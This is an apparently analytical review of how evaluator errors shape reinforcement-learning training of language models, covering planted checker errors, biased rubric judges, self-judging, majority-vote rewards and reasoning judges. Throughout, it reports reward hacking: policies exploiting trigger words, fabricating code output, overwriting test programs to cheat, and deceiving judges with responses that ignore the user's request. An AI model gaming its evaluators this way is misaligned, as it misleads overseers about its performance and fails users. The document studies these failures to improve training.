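Cai, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with a system that solves data-science programming problems. They generated 288 candidates and tested the valid ones three times on each of 56 extra tasks. The target was an overall gain of at least 5 points from previously failed tasks, with a limit on how much results changed elsewhere. Between 26% and 39% of candidates appeared to meet it, depending on how the system produced them. Only two candidates passed the acceptance rule, which used 48 other tasks. One rejected candidate had an estimated gain of 14.6 points from failed tasks, but the lower end of its confidence range was 3.8, just below the 5-point target. Further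 runs confirmed that it improved performance on the extra tasks.

Progress seems to have stalled because the evaluator could not measure small gains, but the percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The limit on changes elsewhere was so loose that a candidate could meet the target and still make the system worse overall. The percentages are also noisy estimates, with ranges as wide as 14% to 65%. The researchers closely examined three rejected candidates and confirmed an improvement in only one.

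By the later generations, in contrast, Hu and Tang's loops had mostly run out of proposals that produced gains large enough to measure. In their exploratory runs, the share of candidates that looked better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The share that truly improved by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%. Another 14% of the late candidates seemed to improve by less than that, but those gains are too small to distinguish from zero with 600 held-out items. Determining whether a 1-point gain is real would take nearly 8,000 items at $v = 0.1$.

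A second test is to restart from the same stalled version and change one thing at a time. One branch gets a better evaluator or more test items, another gets a stronger model to propose changes, and a third continues as before. Each branch gets the same number of proposals and is run several times. If only the better evaluator restarts progress, measurement was the obstacle. Hu and Tang varied both the number of test items and the proposing model on TREC, though they started from the beginning of the loop rather than from a stall. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for their smallest model, the gain with 16 items rose from 13.7 to 26.1 points. Using 256 items as well raised it to 32.8, so both the measurements and the proposals had limited the gain.

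The equivalent test for gradient training is to continue from the stalled checkpoint in two branches, one using the original evaluator and the other a gold evaluator. If the gold scores bring further improvement and the original scores don't, the policy still had room to improve. The researcher then has to find out whether the original evaluator was too noisy or was rewarding the wrong outputs. If averaging many of the original evaluator's scores for each output restarts progress, the obstacle was noise that changes each time the same output is scored.

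## Errors that the trained model can learn to exploit

The equations for random errors treat the false positive rate as a constant, but training changes what the policy produces. If the policy produces more of the outputs that the evaluator wrongly accepts, the false positive rate rises.

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also, by mistake, every answer that contains a certain phrase. The policy uses the phrase by chance in 1% of its outputs, all of them wrong, and 20% of its other outputs are right. The developer trains the policy on the outputs that pass. If the policy learned to solve new problems as easily as it learned to use the phrase, its outputs after training would have the same proportions as the accepted ones, with about 95% right and 5% containing the phrase, and further training would not increase the phrase's share.

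The phrase is usually easier to learn, though, because it works on every problem, while each problem needs its own solution. In the extreme case, accuracy without the phrase stays at 20%. Outputs with the phrase then pass five times as often as the others, so each round of training multiplies the odds of producing the phrase by five. The share of outputs with the phrase grows from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and 86% in four rounds. This can happen without the policy having any information about the checker, as long as it sometimes uses the phrase.

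Real training falls somewhere between these two cases, depending on how quickly the policy learns the task and how quickly it picks up the phrase. Researchers can watch for exploitation by scoring the policy's outputs with a gold evaluator during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce exploitation of LLM judges, explains that a judge that is too generous by a fixed amount shifts its whole score curve up by that amount. A growing gap between the two evaluators' scores is therefore a sign of exploitation, but a steady gap is not, even if it is large.

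### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a perfect checker to see which ones a model would learn to exploit. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They trained two models for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using new problems at every step. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved in a single attempt.

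| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

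Random errors mostly lowered scores by a few points, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Rejecting one answer format did almost no harm, because the models stopped using it. The models even learned to get past a checker that rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes.

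Consistent false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every output passed by about step 50. J was then close to zero, and the policy stopped learning because all the outputs in a group earned the same reward. When the checker accepted answers with the word "Certainly", the policy started its answers with it but still did mostly sound arithmetic. This Qwen model also kept most of its ability, solving 90.0% of problems when given 16 attempts at each, compared with 91.0% for the one trained on a perfect checker.

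The "python" error destroyed the models' ability to solve the problems. They began to write code they could not run and then made up its output. Even with 16 attempts, Qwen solved only 4.0% of the problems. Rad and colleagues' equation does not predict this outcome, because it holds J constant and gives every wrong approach the same chance of passing.

### What makes a trigger spread

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues asked how a perfect checker would rate the outputs that contain a trigger. Their measure, which they call conditional advantage, is an average over those outputs:

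$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains the trigger}\right]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would get from the perfect checker. $C$ is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than the policy's other outputs, and negative if they are right less often.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. The untrained model already used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its outputs. Four of the runs show the pattern.

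| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread whether they were common or rare. They appeared with correct answers, so learning the task also made them more frequent, and accuracy then levelled off. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage did no harm, because the policy moved towards correct answers, which seldom contained them. Common ones could spread before the policy made that shift. With the trigger "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

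Gupta and Joshi summarise this result by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, but the four runs above don't fit a simple product. The product is negative both for "let me verify" (−0.008), which had the best outcome, and for "reason step by" (−0.017), which had the worst. The two runs with positive products had outcomes in between. Keeping the two factors separate, as Egashira and colleagues do, is more accurate.

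How reliably the error occurs also matters. When the checker accepted wrong outputs containing "python" only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100 but ended below the clean run. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on the true verdicts, so making the error less reliable doesn't change it.

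A simpler explanation is that the policy learns to use the trigger only if outputs with it pass more often than its other outputs. If outputs with the trigger are nearly always wrong and pass half the time, they have an advantage only while fewer than half of the other outputs are right. Both models began at around 20% accuracy, so they probably reached 50% early in training. An evaluator error that occurs every time does not lose its advantage in this way.

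A checker's initial false positive rate is a poor guide to how good the trained policy will be. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The narrower range produced fewer false positives at the start but a worse policy, especially for OLMo. This is probably because accepting errors in only one direction rewards the policy for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

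These experiments use artificial errors and a single kind of arithmetic problem, but the main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. Starting from a different model changed some outcomes. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word had no effect on it. But most versions of the error that accepted approximate answers made its accuracy collapse, probably because it could already produce near misses easily.

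### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

Consistent false positives don't always become more common during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted. The Python problems in MBPP have about three tests each, and those in the extended version, MBPP+, have about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 problems. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five otherwise identical runs used the extra tests.

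After 400 steps, the training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra ones. But when both sets of models were scored with the extra tests on 292 unused problems, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a loss of less than 1.5 points as acceptable, and the upper confidence bound on the loss was 0.75. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share hardly changed during training. In a longer experiment with two other small models, the equivalent share didn't grow over 800 steps either.

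This is good evidence that the policy did not learn to exploit the tests, but weaker evidence that the errors did no harm. Even the models trained on the extra tests improved by only about 2 points on the unused problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The extra tests are also sometimes wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that only 48% were clearly wrong.

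Even so, the reward often favoured wrong programs. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every program that passed was a false positive, so the update reinforced only wrong programs. On problems where Zhang's check before training had found weak tests, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest.

Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the model already made and did not lead it to learn new ones. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and on the problem with the largest number of clear errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. This fits the example at the start of the section. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem does not help on the next, so the policy has no general trick to learn. When right and wrong programs both pass, they earn the same reward, so comparing them gives the wrong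 ones no advantage.

A model can learn to exploit a fixed checker when one strategy works on many problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which a model must infer a rule from examples, but the checker tests only whether the model labels the examples correctly. Policies learned to list the labels without finding a rule. From about step 250, their training reward and true performance diverged.

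### Biases planted in rubric judges

LLM judges can have biases that apply to almost any output, which makes these biases more likely to be exploitable. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge that scored outputs against a rubric. A second judge checked each output for one feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and the score rose by 0.5 if the feature was present. They trained Qwen3-4B with four such biases on each of two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical advice.

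The policy began to exploit six of the eight biases, each at some point between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation by a growing gap between the biased and original scores and by the feature becoming common among high-scoring outputs. The policy never exploited the other two biases during the runs. The researchers suspect that those features were too rare in the kinds of text involved, and that the policy might still have found them with longer training.

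Exploitation started earlier when the feature was more closely associated with good work. For the first 60 steps, Wang and colleagues divided the odds of finding the feature in successful outputs by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones. Exploitation started at steps 68 and 116 in the two runs where this ratio was just above 1, and at steps 460 and 478 in the two where it was between 0.5 and 0.6. This matches the finding that triggers associated with right answers spread more easily, although there were only six runs.

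Once exploitation had begun, how easily the model could produce a feature affected how quickly its use spread. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The format bias was also the only one whose exploitation spread slowly.

A bias could start late and still do harm. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the original judge, and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise. However, the planted biases were large. Wang and colleagues counted any original score above 0.5 as a success, and the bonus was as large as the gap between zero and that threshold. A subtler bias might take much longer to spread.

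Policies have also exploited weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe several runs in which a policy trained against an LLM judge ended up writing outputs with almost no content.

### Error rates that go out of date

Error rates measured before training may not hold during training. The reference-free verifier from the earlier audits rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones in a test outside training. If it accepted 95% of right answers in both cases, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. For a policy that is right half the time, keeping only accepted answers would raise accuracy to 75% at the higher rejection rate, but only to 53% at the lower one.

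Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier also rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, with rates of 49% for the hardest quarter and 0.6% for the easiest. A policy that moves on to harder problems could therefore lose useful rewards even if its answers do not become more misleading.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study of medical rubrics that provides some direct evidence from training. A weak judge gave the policy credit for more and more criteria as training went on, and the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not actually met grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. With the leaky test suites, the share of false positives stayed flat. Because error rates can change during training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end.

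### Policies that grade their own answers

Some developers use a model to judge its own outputs, which removes the need for human labels or a separate evaluator, but the model may accept the same mistakes it makes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether making mistakes and accepting them go together. They introduced errors into good responses and asked Gemini 3 Flash to correct them, sometimes with feedback on what was wrong. The same model then judged pairs of revisions by a smaller model, where only one revision in each pair had fixed the error.

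Gemini picked the right revision 87.7% of the time for errors that it could correct unaided, and 72.2% of the time for errors that it could correct only with feedback. The 15.5-point drop suggests that a model's weaknesses in correcting errors also affect its judging. But errors that are hard to fix may also be hard for any judge to notice, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model's own weaknesses caused the drop. The experiment involved no training, so it didn't test whether a model would learn to exploit these errors.

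*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained models on their own judgments. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its true accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

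The rise in false positives came mainly from changes in the answers. When Zhou used the original, untrained judge throughout, its false positive rate on one sample still rose from 65% to 89%. The new wrong answers were shorter and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes. In a control experiment, Zhou based the reward on correctness instead of the judge's verdicts, and the judge did not become more lenient.

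The possible inflation depends on how often the policy is wrong. If its accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1 - a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \leq 1 - a$$

For any evaluator, the gap between the acceptance rate and the model's accuracy can't exceed the model's error rate, because an acceptance rate can't exceed 100%. At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points, and in Zhou's experiment it reached 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84%, and self-training produced a gap of only 9 points.

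The experiment is harsher than much real training because Zhou held accuracy down by preventing the policy from reasoning at length. The same model can solve 93% of these problems when it reasons freely. Even correct rewards raised accuracy by only 3 points, so the results show how far a self-judge can be fooled but give little evidence of how much real learning was lost. The inflation also depended on chance, appearing in three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge.

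The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's. Under this second rule, a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake, so the false positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems. In a further experiment, Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem and used the resulting verdicts as the reward. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge became slightly less reliable when it had to write its own solution first.

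Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had more success with self-judging in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and used an unchanged copy of the model as the judge. The judge saw only the final expression, which it could check with a little arithmetic. The policy learned to exploit the judge under three of the four sets of instructions they tried, but under the fourth and most explicit set, it improved by about 20%, much as it did with an exact checker.

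Self-judging also worked on integration problems. The judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones, so J was about 0.8, and the policy kept improving, as the theory of random errors predicts. However, the false positive rate rose slowly during training. In a longer experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems and reached 43% on a university integration exam before levelling off. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8% improvement, but the exam has only 20 problems, so each is worth 5 percentage points. They suspect that the unchanged judge caused the plateau, but did not test this by replacing it.

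### Majority votes as rewards

A policy can also supply its own reward without a judge. In majority voting, it answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training rewards every output that matches the label, so the majority grows. At least on the training questions, the most this can do is make the policy always give the answer that was already its most common. Accuracy on a question therefore rises towards 100% if that answer is right and falls towards zero if it is wrong.

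Rewards can look accurate at first even when many labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of the labels but 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training. On hard questions, a policy's wrong answers vary widely, so most of them don't match the wrong label and correctly earn no reward.

This protection disappears as the answers become more alike. Suppose half of the questions have a wrong label. On those questions, 20% of outputs match the label and earn a false reward, and another 10% are right but earn nothing. If every reward on the other questions is correct, then 85% of all rewards are correct. Once the policy always gives its most common answer, its outputs match the label every time. Its average reward is then at the maximum, but every reward on the mislabelled questions is false, so only 50% of all rewards are correct.

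In one majority-vote run from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising, according to Gupta and Joshi. Small training sets prevented collapse, but on large ones every reward of this type that the study tested eventually led to it, and even the most stable did so by roughly 1,000 steps.

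Reward accuracy can drop without the policy becoming worse. In the example above, a policy with 50% correct rewards still answers half of the questions correctly, which may be more than it did before training. But in some runs the policy does become much worse. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose. Reinforcing each question's most common answer probably wouldn't lower accuracy that much by itself. A policy could also reach full agreement by giving the same answer to every question, which would explain such a low figure.

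Majority voting can still be useful in short runs. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, although the model may have seen those problems before. Average accuracy can also hide losses. Across three models in another study, training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and added the ability to solve only 0.7%, even though accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

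Self-generated rewards seem to work when the verdict depends on something the policy can't change by writing differently. Simonds and colleagues' best judge checked a short calculation, and Zhou's improved judge solved the problem itself. The policy can fool a judge that only checks whether an answer looks right, and a majority vote rewards a wrong answer once the policy has settled on it. The policy's starting ability also matters, because frequent right answers leave fewer mistakes to reinforce. Trusted labels could provide an outside check when the model has none of its own.

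### What the survey of 58 studies concludes

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce it than on how often it occurs. They argue that random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives make performance plateau or collapse, and consistent errors that the policy can't exploit have limited effects or lower accuracy gradually. This explains why researchers who added random errors often found training robust, while others saw a small initial error ruin a policy.

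Part of the conclusion is true by definition. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so whether an error counts as exploitable depends on whether it spreads. The distinction is useful to developers only if they can make it before training. A trigger's frequency and conditional advantage help with this, but developers can measure them only if they know the trigger. Zhang's check of 16 programs per problem predicted where false positives would occur, but not whether the policy would learn to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi point out that there is no theory of exploitable errors comparable to Rad and colleagues' equation for random ones.

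The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Nearly all the training studies use Qwen models, few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks are mathematical. This matters because some models exploit errors more readily than others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models could cheat by overwriting the program that tested their answers, but only two of eight learned to. In another part of the study, six models first trained on examples of which 1.2% contained cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

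Several of the main results also come from a single run, or from one pairing of policy and judge. This is a serious weakness when the policy has to find an error by chance before it can exploit it. In one experiment with an LLM judge, five of ten runs with the same setup collapsed, so a single run could have suggested either that training was stable or that it was not. For agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, the survey found audits of the evaluators but no studies of what happens when a policy is trained against those evaluators.

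## Whether stronger evaluators raise the limit

If a policy exploits an evaluator's mistakes, an obvious remedy is to use an evaluator that makes fewer of them. Some evidence supports this. Larger reward models raised the peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Plesner and colleagues got a better policy from a 30-billion-parameter judge than from a 4-billion-parameter one.

A stronger evaluator's remaining mistakes may also be harder to find. With the checker that accepts every answer containing a certain phrase, the phrase spread from 1% of outputs to most of them in three rounds of training. Starting from one output in a million, it would need nine rounds, so making the phrase 10,000 times rarer only triples the time it takes to spread. The extra time helps if the policy learns the task meanwhile, because the phrase loses its advantage once other outputs pass too. On open-ended tasks,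 such a phrase may never lose its advantage, because there is usually room for a higher score.

### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger judges on open-ended requests, using the gold-evaluator design. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of its judgments.

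The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The main runs had no KL penalty. The gold judge scored each policy's responses to 1,000 new requests throughout training.

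All the non-reasoning judges led to overoptimisation. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later. KL penalties of four strengths did not prevent the fall in tests with the 14B judge and the Llama policy.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

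The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses would not have predicted this. The table reports that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimisation |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Overoptimisation |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High gold scores |
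| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High gold scores |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Between low and high effort |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Overoptimisation |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation of the gold judge | 86.0 | Overoptimisation |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, but training against the 4B judge gave better results. Giving the 14B judge a rubric that the gold judge wrote for each request produced the highest agreement in the table but did not prevent overoptimisation.

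The policies' gold scores rose with the amount of reasoning the judge wrote, which averaged 43 tokens for the low-effort judge, 200 for the medium-effort judge and 982 for the standard one. A judge that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, was no better to train on than the non-reasoning judges. Size also made a difference, since gold scores declined even with the 1.7B reasoning judge, though less than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

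### Why the gold scores were misleading

Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found that its high gold scores came from deception rather than better answers. Throughout the sample, the policy had learned to write responses that did not do what the user asked but misled the judge into giving high marks. The gold judge was already instructed to mark down outputs crafted to win a high score. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it.

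The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in training but graded the responses on Arena-Hard-V2. This policy won most of its creative-writing comparisons there. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares two responses at a time, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, while OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 86.8%. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

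A gold judge can't reveal errors that it shares with the training judge, which would explain these results. The non-reasoning judges had easily exploited errors that the gold judge didn't share, so it caught the resulting outputs. The reasoning judges seem to have had fewer such errors that the policy could find. But over 1,200 steps the policy produced more than a million outputs, and it eventually found a rare error that the reasoning judge and the gold judge both made.

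Imitating the gold judge's reasoning may have helped by making the smaller judges more careful or by giving them the gold judge's blind spots. Either would raise the policies' gold scores, so the scores don't show which happened. Training the small judges on the reasoning of a different strong model would help distinguish these explanations. The slow rise before step 700 may include real improvement, but the gold judge was also the main measure of that improvement.

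Reasoning judges also require a lot of compute. In these experiments, four machines with eight GPUs each trained the policy while another four ran the judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

### Evaluator accuracy and training results

An evaluator's accuracy has some value in predicting the results of training. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how well evaluators could compare an answer with a reference answer, using 2,000 answers, half of them right, each labelled by at least two people. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, using evaluators of different accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

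This result comes from one small policy and four LLM judges with accuracies of 61%, 81%, 92% and 95%. If there is a threshold, it could be anywhere between 81% and 92%, and it might differ for another policy or task.

The harm from the 81% judge is hard to explain with random errors. Because half of the test answers are right, accuracy equals $(1 + J)/2$, so this judge has a J of 0.62. By Rad and colleagues' equation, such a judge should slow learning without reversing it. Either its errors were more common on the policy's own answers than on the test, or the policy learned to exploit them. The judge's accuracy does depend heavily on which answers it grades. On 1,000 answers that had divided five strong judges, it was right only 51.5% of the time, less than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

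An evaluator's accuracy depends on access to reference answers as well as on size. When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference answers, Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 95.8% to 78.9%, below the 81.1% that Qwen3-1.7B achieved with the answers.

More accurate answer verifiers have produced only small gains over rule-based checkers. On the main test, the rule-based program Math-Verify scored 67%, while three versions of xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, scored between 82% and 92%. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify for rewards improved the policy by only 0.8 points over Math-Verify. They also report a gain of 2.3 points from a verifier that applies rules first and then a model, which increased training time by 25.7%. TinyV's second check on rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%. The studies used different models and benchmarks,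 so the methods can't be ranked by these gains.

The gains are small partly because rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which tends to slow training without misdirecting it. Another reason is that average test scores can exaggerate how much better a stronger checker is on the kinds of answers used in training. Math-Verify did worst on multiple-choice and text answers, where it was right little more than half the time. On numerical answers, which are common in mathematics training, it scored 85.6%, against 93.8% for the largest xVerify model.

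A better verifier can also introduce new errors that a policy can exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Huang and colleagues used a fine-tuned model that writes out its verdict as the verifier. The policy's reward diverged from the oracle's score at about step 450. A verifier that only outputs a score was not exploitable in the same way, though the reasoning-judge study might suggest the opposite.

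An evaluator that withstands attacks may still be exploited in training. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied reward models that score each step of a solution. One resisted attacks that used its own gradients to search for weaknesses, but a policy still learned to exploit it. In a GRPO run, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's responses, which means much of the gain had depended on wording.

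A less accurate evaluator is sometimes better to train on. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a judge that checks each response against a list of requirements for that request. Gupta and Joshi report that this judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgments, but trained better policies.

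### Scores that hardly differ

The usual accuracy test for a reward model counts how often the better of two outputs gets the higher score, regardless of the size of the difference. Razin and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even an accurate reward model can be slow to train on if it gives a policy's outputs nearly the same score.

To see why, suppose that training multiplies the probability of each output $y$ by $e^{t\,r(y)}$ and then rescales, where $r(y)$ is its score and $t$ grows as training continues. The average score and the average true quality then change at the rates

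$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \text{Var}(r) \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \text{Cov}(q, r)$$

over the outputs of the current policy. If the scores hardly vary, both rates are small, even when the evaluator ranks every output correctly.

For example, suppose a policy produces three outputs equally often, with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Evaluator A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks every pair correctly. Evaluator B scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, which ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly. The covariance between score and true quality is 0.0033 for A and 0.15 for B, so true quality initially rises 45 times as fast with B.

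Later in training, A overtakes B. With B, average quality rises from 0.5 to a peak of 0.69, then falls back towards 0.5 as the policy settles on the middle output. With A, quality takes about 18 times as long to reach 0.69 but continues towards 1. A developer with a small training budget would do better with B, although B's errors impose a limit that A does not have.

The effect of close scores depends on the training method. GRPO's updates don't shrink when scores are close together, so it loses little speed unless the scores also contain fresh noise. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, is affected more by small score differences. A KL penalty of fixed strength has more effect when scores are close together, because there is less reward to outweigh it.

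Even a perfect verifier can provide very little information if it gives only yes-or-no verdicts. If a policy is right 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight outputs contain a right answer, and the rest give GRPO no learning signal. The same verifier would be far more useful to a policy that is right half the time. An evaluator's usefulness therefore depends on what the policy currently writes.

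Developers can sometimes increase the differences between scores without changing the judge. Liu and colleagues used the average of all the possible scores as the reward, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, instead of the single most likely score. Suppose a judge is choosing between 7 and 8, and gives 8 a probability of 30% for one response and 10% for another. The rewards are then 7.3 and 7.1 instead of 7 for both.

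Reward variance might explain why the checklist judge did better than its accuracy suggested, although the survey does not report how much the judge's scores varied. It does not explain why the non-reasoning judges failed, because the policies trained against them quickly learned to get high scores for the wrong outputs.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong things

A judge may apply its rubric correctly and still favour worse outputs if the rubric is poor. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the judge's errors from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the much stronger gpt-oss-120b. The gold evaluator was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus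 4.6.

In this study, the weak medical judge gave credit wrongly more and more often during training. The same happened in science, where the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited rose from 63% to 75%. Under the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same increase under the weak medical judge as the smaller one.

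The strong judge also led to a better result on HealthBench, the medical benchmark. With the weak judge, the policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the policy was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. This higher score suggests that the stronger judge raised the peak rather than only delaying it.

Both judges credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, implied the required content without stating it, or merely covered a related topic. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong judge, but the mix was almost the same. This supports the idea that stronger judges make fewer errors more than the idea that their errors are less obvious.

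Even the strong judge could not compensate for the rubric's flaws. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it compared medical responses using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

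The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% went to checking that the content was correct or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the policy met more of the criteria about including things (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. Its responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than to list every way an answer could mislead.

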